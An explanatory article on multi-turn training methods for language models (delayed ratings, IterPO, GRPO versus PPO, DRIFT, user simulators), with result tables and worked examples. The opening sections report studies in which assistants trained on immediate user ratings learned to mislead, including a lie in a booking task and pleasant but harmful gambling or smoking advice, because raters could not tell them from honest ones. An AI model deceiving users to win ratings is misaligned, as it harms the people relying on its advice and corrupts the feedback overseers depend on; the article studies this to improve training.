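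| When the simulated customers gave the training labels | People's first rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the decision | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After learning the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The misleading and honest assistants received almost the same first ratings, so people who judged only the conversation could not tell them apart. Delayed ratings also helped on other tasks. On a benchmark of made-up facts, where higher scores are better, the original Llama 3 model scored 0.44, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the model trained on delayed ratings scored 0.50.

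The human test was artificial. Participants chose from a few fixed questions and read prepared answers, and each purchase had one requirement that it either met or didn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

How much hindsight helps depends on how long after the conversation the user rates the model. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, users who gave their rating after trying to travel would have known about the lie. Simulated users who asked for advice about gambling or smoking did rate the model after acting on its advice, but the simulation gave them a pleasant first experience, and their ratings went up. Collecting ratings a day later would still reward that advice, because the harm from smoking takes years to appear.

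## Are special multi-turn algorithms needed?

Jiang and colleagues at Meta object that people can rarely supply preferences between whole conversations when the conversations are long, and that methods that learn from such preferences need algorithms built specially for multi-turn training. Their alternative, Iterative Policy Optimization (IterPO), first posted in November 2025, uses logged conversations and ordinary single-turn tools. The first objection is largely right, because reading two conversations takes so long. The second applies to some methods much more than to others.

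### What each method adds to standard tools

Common training libraries can fit a reward model, run DPO on pairs of replies, and run reinforcement learning on single replies. The table lists what each method needs beyond that.

| Method | Addition to standard tools | When someone must play the user |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO | A preference model for whole conversations and a critic that values each turn | Throughout training |
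| M-DPO | A mask over text the model did not write | Between rounds |
| DMPO | The same mask and a weight for each turn | Only while collecting the dataset |
| REFUEL | A second continuation from the middle of each conversation, and a squared-error loss | Between rounds |

M-DPO and DMPO hardly count as special algorithms. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls extending a single-turn preference loss over a whole dialogue straightforward. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's open-source training tool, *DPO Trainer*, the chosen and rejected examples can already contain tool calls and the tools' responses. A developer can therefore use a whole agent run as each example, after checking that the loss skips the tools' text. The documentation lists no turn-weighted loss like DMPO's, but adding one only means multiplying each turn's log-ratio by a weight before summing the results.

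REFUEL's loss is also short, and its extra work is in the sampling. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that REFUEL doesn't use a critic as MTPO does, so the complaint fits MTPO best. Even for MTPO, the code is probably easier to get than a realistic user who is available throughout training.

### How IterPO works

IterPO is designed for batch-online training. Each round has five steps:

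1. The company deploys the current policy $\pi$ and logs complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. For every reply in the logs, it works out the return, which is the reward that followed, discounted for delay.
3. It fits a Q-function that predicts this return from the conversation so far and the reply.
4. It trains the policy on single replies to the logged histories, with the Q-function as the reward model.
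5. It deploys the new policy and starts again.

If a conversation has only a final reward $R$, a reply $k$ replies before the end has the return $\gamma^k R$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the conversation ends in a deal worth 1, the reply at $k = 2$ has a return of 0.81. Fitting the Q-function to these returns is ordinary reward modelling. Jiang and colleagues put a small trainable network on top of a frozen copy of the language model, and fit that network afresh in every round because the returns apply only to the policy that produced them.

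For step 4 they use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains a critic to predict how well a reply should score. GRPO instead compares several replies to the same prompt, as He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, explain. If $G$ replies receive the scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of reply $i$ is

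$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in replies with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. To prevent large jumps, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

for each token, where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token in a good reply brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%.

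IterPO samples eight replies to each logged history. The Q-function scores them at once, so nobody has to continue the eight conversations.

### Why better single replies make better conversations

Although the model is trained one reply at a time, each reply's score includes the rest of the conversation. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy's replies have at least as high an average Q-value as the old policy's in every state, the new policy is at least as good over whole conversations.

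The argument goes one turn at a time. If the new policy writes only the first reply and the old policy writes everything after it, the average result is the average Q-value of the new policy's first reply, which is at least the old policy's value. If the new policy also writes the second reply, the same comparison applies in whatever state the conversation has reached, so the average result again cannot fall. Repeating this step through the last turn replaces the old policy completely without lowering the average result.

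The proof assumes exact Q-values in every state, including states that only the new policy reaches. A second theorem allows for errors, but the experiments used no KL penalty. Without that penalty, when the Q-values have errors, the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement and only limits how much worse the new policy can be. If the Q-values may be off by 0.05 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, that limit is $2\times0.05/(1-0.9)=1$, about as large as the best score in any of the experiments.

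### IterPO on the clarifying question

Suppose a company logs 400 conversations that begin with the ambiguous request, and the model asks a question in half of them. About 80 of the 200 users who get a question reply, which is worth 10, and the other 120 leave. Ignoring discounting, the Q-function learns that asking is worth about 4 and answering 3. If four of GRPO's eight replies ask and four answer, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so asking has an advantage of +1, answering has an advantage of −1, and training moves the model towards asking. With the discount of 0.9 from the experiments, asking is worth 3.6, which is still more than answering.

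IterPO gets this case right because it averages over users before comparing replies. M-DPO compares outcomes first, so it loses information about how much better the good outcome was.

The estimate is less reliable if the model rarely asks. If it asks 5% of the time, the log contains about 20 questions, and there is roughly a one in eight chance that five or fewer of the users reply. In that case, asking appears to be worth at most 2.5, and training teaches the model to ask less. GRPO makes such errors more harmful because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. If the Q-function rated the replies 3.00 and 3.01, the advantages would again be −1 and +1.

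Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting more varied data, for instance by prompting the model to vary its tone or reply length. The logged returns would then come from a different policy than the one being improved, so fitting the Q-function would need a correction and would no longer be ordinary reward modelling.

### Six negotiation tasks

The experiments cover six negotiation tasks between two language models. In Craigslist the trained model sells an item, in Ultimatum it splits a sum of money, and in Deal or No Deal it divides books, hats and balls. In CaSiNo two campers share supplies, and in Job Interview a recruiter and a candidate settle five terms of employment. In Alliance two parties settle five questions about a project. Both sides started as Qwen-2.5-7B, and only one was trained. Each run had four rounds of 400 conversations, and the researchers repeated it with three random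 seeds.

The table shows the average discounted reward on new scenarios. Each task has its own scale, so only comparisons within a column make sense.

| Training | Craigslist | Ultimatum | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Job Interview | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
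| Multi-turn KTO | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| PPO on logged conversations | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| ArCHer | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Single-turn GRPO | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| IterPO | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

ArCHer, an earlier method, also learns the value of whole replies, but it uses several critics that need careful tuning. Single-turn GRPO is IterPO with a discount factor of zero, so a reply gets credit only for its immediate reward.

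IterPO did best on five of the six tasks. Looking ahead helped most in Deal or No Deal, where IterPO scored 0.70 and single-turn GRPO scored 0.58, though the GRPO score has a standard error of 0.06. It made almost no difference on Craigslist, where the scores were 0.55 and 0.54. A seller there can do well by holding out for a good price and closing quickly, and IterPO's seller learned to make fewer proposals and fewer concessions.

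In Job Interview, the trained recruiter revealed its private priorities in 11% of conversations, down from 25%, and made concessions on the point the candidate cared about in 80%, up from 52%. In one Deal or No Deal example, the two models agreed in substance on who wanted what before training, but got lost in score calculations and never reached a deal. After four rounds of training, the trained model proposed a workable split in its first reply after the scripted opening, and each side got 8 of its 10 possible points.

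On CaSiNo, IterPO scored 0.45 and multi-turn KTO 0.54. KTO was trained only on whether each conversation ended in agreement, with that label applied to every reply. Reaching any agreement may have been the main difficulty on this task, since IterPO's model still failed to reach one in about a quarter of its last-round conversations. A plain success label can therefore be enough, and is much easier to collect than a score.

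The results also depend on which round's policy is used. The table uses the policy with the best training score, a choice a company could also make. After the fourth round, IterPO's Alliance score on new scenarios was only 0.51, below KTO's 0.60, so it led on four tasks instead of five. Alliance is also an odd test of bargaining, because the same deal is always best for both sides, even though its prompts include a warning that the other side probably has opposing preferences.

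With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, IterPO was clearly ahead on only two tasks, Job Interview and Alliance. On CaSiNo, where the untrained model scored 0.02, IterPO reached 0.06 and KTO 0.23. Jiang and colleagues say the starting model has to succeed often enough to give a useful signal, and that better prompting or some fine-tuning may be needed first.

None of the baselines learned from comparisons between whole conversations, so the experiments don't show whether IterPO is better than MTPO, M-DPO, DMPO or REFUEL. PPO normally generates new conversations as it trains, but the PPO baseline learned only from each round's logged batch. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about how well ordinary multi-turn PPO would do.

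The deployment was also simulated, with a fixed language model playing the other side only while the logs were being collected. The closest evidence from real users is the live test of the chatbot Ash, whose developers used a similar method with DPO instead of GRPO.

### Conversations without a score

IterPO needs a numerical score for every conversation. A sale can be scored by its price and a support request by whether it was resolved, but a history lesson or a conversation about grief has no obvious score. Most people who leave a conversation don't rate it, and training a reward model on comparisons between conversations would require the labels that IterPO was meant to avoid.

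Because IterPO uses a score, it also maximises average worth rather than win rate, so it has no equivalent of MTPO's mixed policy for circular preferences. Its discount factor favours shorter conversations, since with $\gamma=0.9$ each further turn reduces the final reward by a tenth. Part of IterPO's gain in the negotiations came from shorter conversations, but undiscounted rewards also rose on all six tasks.

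### GRPO on whole conversations

Developers who have a simulated user can apply GRPO to complete conversations. In the procedure *MIMESIS* (2026) describes, the policy holds a group of conversations for each task with a simulator that stays fixed throughout training. GRPO compares their scores, and the loss uses the same mask as M-DPO. In the simplest version, every reply in a conversation gets the same advantage. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* uses this version as its baseline, with 128 conversations per update, eight for each of 16 prompts.

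The same formula that suits IterPO can go wrong here, because the scores now depend partly on how each user happens to respond. Suppose the model asks the clarifying question in one conversation out of eight and answers directly in the other seven. If the user replies, the scores are one 10 and seven 3s, and the question's advantage is +2.65. If the user leaves, the scores are one 0 and seven 3s, and its advantage is −2.65. The division makes a gain of 7 and a loss of 3 count equally. Since users leave more often than they reply, the average advantage is −0.53, and training makes the model ask the question even less often.

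The division does less harm when the group contains more questions. With groups of eight, a model that asks half the time is still pushed towards asking on average, but one that asks less than about 37% of the time is pushed away from it. Larger groups lower this threshold, and leaving out the division removes it. Under IterPO, a single question among eight replies would get +2.65 every time, because its score is the average, 4.

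The two approaches also differ in how much computation they need. A group of eight 10-turn conversations takes 80 replies from the model and 72 messages from the simulated user. IterPO can also generate 80 replies by sampling eight candidates at each of ten logged histories, with no user messages during training, but it must first collect the logs and fit the Q-function. A four-round run took 3 to 27 hours on two GPUs, depending on the task.

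### Is the simulator worth its cost?

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares training on stored histories with training on full simulated conversations, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and two tasks. In one, the model helps a user edit a document and is scored on the overlap with a target text. In the other, it guides a simulated student to the answer to a mathematics problem.

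| Training | Document editing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| CollabLLM's offline DPO | 33.1 | 82.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on stored histories | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| GRPO with a prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| GRPO with a fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training on full conversations helped in mathematics even with the simple simulator, but in document editing it made the model worse than no training at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simulated users accepting bad edits that a real person would reject. Fine-tuning the simulator fixed the problem, but the final score was less than a point above that from training on stored histories, well within the variation between runs.

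The paper describes the fine-tuned simulator as matched to human behaviour, but the simulator learned from conversations in which a larger Qwen model played the user. The experiment shows that the choice of simulator matters, but not that real people would see the same improvement. Policy training also used groups of 32 conversations and 32 GPUs, which is a lot of hardware for a model of this size.

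Wang and colleagues also prove that a simulator's errors can add up over a conversation in the same way as a policy's errors on unfamiliar histories. If the gap between simulated and real users, as their theorem measures it, is 0.1 at every turn, the resulting error in the total reward is at most 1.5 times the largest possible reward per turn for a 5-turn conversation, and 5.5 times for a 10-turn one. These are worst cases, but they are a reason to prefer real logs for long conversations.

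### GRPO or PPO?

GRPO gives every reply in a conversation the same credit and estimates the expected reward from a small group. PPO's critic estimates a separate value for each point in the conversation. In the clarifying-question example, a good critic would value the start at 3.5 if the model asks the question half the time. The question then gets a credit of +6.5 when the user replies and −3.5 when the user leaves, which averages to the correct +0.5 across conversations.

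*Turn-PPO* compared two versions of PPO on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Token-PPO treats each token as an action, while Turn-PPO treats each complete reply as an action.

| Model and task | Turn-PPO | Token-PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B on Sokoban | 3.74 | 2.90 | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5 3B on Sokoban | 2.29 | 1.93 | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5 3B on WebShop | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
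| Qwen3 1.7B on WebShop, with reasoning | 0.55 | 0.54 | Collapsed |
| Qwen3 1.7B on WebShop, without reasoning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

GRPO training collapsed in three of the five cases. To try to fix this in the WebShop case, the researchers removed the division by the standard deviation, then the KL penalty, and then used more prompts with fewer attempts at each. The last change delayed the collapse, but none prevented it. They think that equal credit makes the model train too much on easy turns, and that estimates from a group are too noisy when the environment is unpredictable.

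Treating a whole reply as one action makes it possible to discount later results. With a discount factor of 0.99, a result ten turns away keeps 90% of its value, but a result 2,000 tokens away keeps about two billionths, so Token-PPO has to set the factor to 1. Treating replies as single actions adds no computation because it changes only how the loss is calculated.

PPO has drawbacks too. It trains a second network, whose learning rate had to be five to ten times the policy's, and small changes to either rate could ruin a run. GRPO doesn't need a second network, which helps to explain its popularity. The evidence on equal credit is also mixed, since *UserRL* got its best results in simulated dialogues by giving every turn the same credit. Results from a shopping task and a puzzle are a poor guide to conversation, so developers would have to test both algorithms on their own task. *Implicit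 Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that many successful methods for scoring intermediate steps work only if those steps can be checked. A question to a user is harder to check than a step in a proof.

### Can weighted imitation replace reinforcement learning?

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler tools. A fixed model makes several attempts at each problem, receiving the same message to try again after each wrong answer. *DRIFT* then applies ordinary fine-tuning to the final answers, weighting each run $\tau$ in proportion to $e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the run's return. The weights come from DPO's formula for the best policy, applied to a whole run instead of a single reply.

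Experiments compared DRIFT with UFO, a method that runs reinforcement learning on new multi-turn attempts, and with ordinary fine-tuning on five-turn runs. Two models were trained on mathematics and tested on six sets of mathematical and general questions, with up to five attempts per question. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 60.5% with DRIFT, 60.2% with UFO and 54.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 55.6%, 56.1% and 50.0%, respectively. DRIFT's computing time grew only slightly as the number of turns increased, while UFO's grew substantially.

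So reinforcement learning may not be necessary when the environment is predictable and an answer can be checked. With real users, DRIFT would give lucky conversations far too much weight, whereas M-DPO gives them too little. In the clarifying-question example with $\beta=1$, DRIFT would give a conversation worth 10 $e^7\approx1{,}100$ times the weight of one worth 3. If every reply counted in the loss, the model would ask 99.8% of the time instead of the correct 73%. It would ask 92% of the time even if only one user in a hundred replied, when asking would be worth 0.1 on average.

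Mu and colleagues limit DRIFT to short tasks with fixed feedback and leave open-ended dialogue to later work. DRIFT also imitates only the final answer, which suits correction better than conversation. Every earlier answer in their tasks was wrong, but an earlier reply in a dialogue may be the clarifying question that made the result possible.

*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared GRPO with DPO and a related loss, CPO, in a grid world and a racing task with shared control. DPO and CPO could make a policy worse when the rejected examples were not actually bad, and they had trouble recovering several different good ways of acting. Adding an imitation term made GRPO more robust in some settings. Neither task is a dialogue, but rejected conversations often contain good replies, so DPO and CPO probably also risk making dialogue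 policies worse.

### What training libraries offer

Training libraries have mostly settled on standard reinforcement learning with a multi-turn loop around it. *From Responses To Trajectories*, a talk about Hugging Face's TRL library, explains that training on trajectories keeps GRPO's objective but replaces single replies with multi-turn runs. The hard part then is coordinating environments, tools, masks and rewards. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes a GRPO trainer that runs the tool-call loop without custom code. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends an environment that keeps its state between turns when later observations depend on earlier actions, as they do in any conversation.

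Other libraries look similar. *Multi-turn Rollout Support*, from the open-source reinforcement learning library verl, describes a setting that turns on multi-turn generation. verl's *Interaction System for Multi-turn RL Training* covers conversational feedback during training, with scores for individual turns. NVIDIA's *Training Tutorials* use GRPO to teach an office assistant to call tools in several steps. Thinking Machines' *Multiturn Training*, written for the company's Tinker service, gives guessing games and tic-tac-toe as examples. For preferences, the company's introductory documentation describes comparisons between two completions of the same prompt.

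Most of these examples use tools or games, where a program can respond to the model. For dialogue, nano-verl's *Recipe* packages CollabLLM's method and lets developers set the number of user turns and repeated continuations. Developers don't have to write a new training loop, but they still have to specify a simulated user and choose how to weight the parts of the score. The library can't verify that the simulated user behaves like their customers.

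This kind of documentation shows which methods are easy to run, but the leading laboratories may use different ones for their own chat models. Published accounts of large open models, such as Llama 3 and Olmo 3, mostly describe standard methods like DPO.
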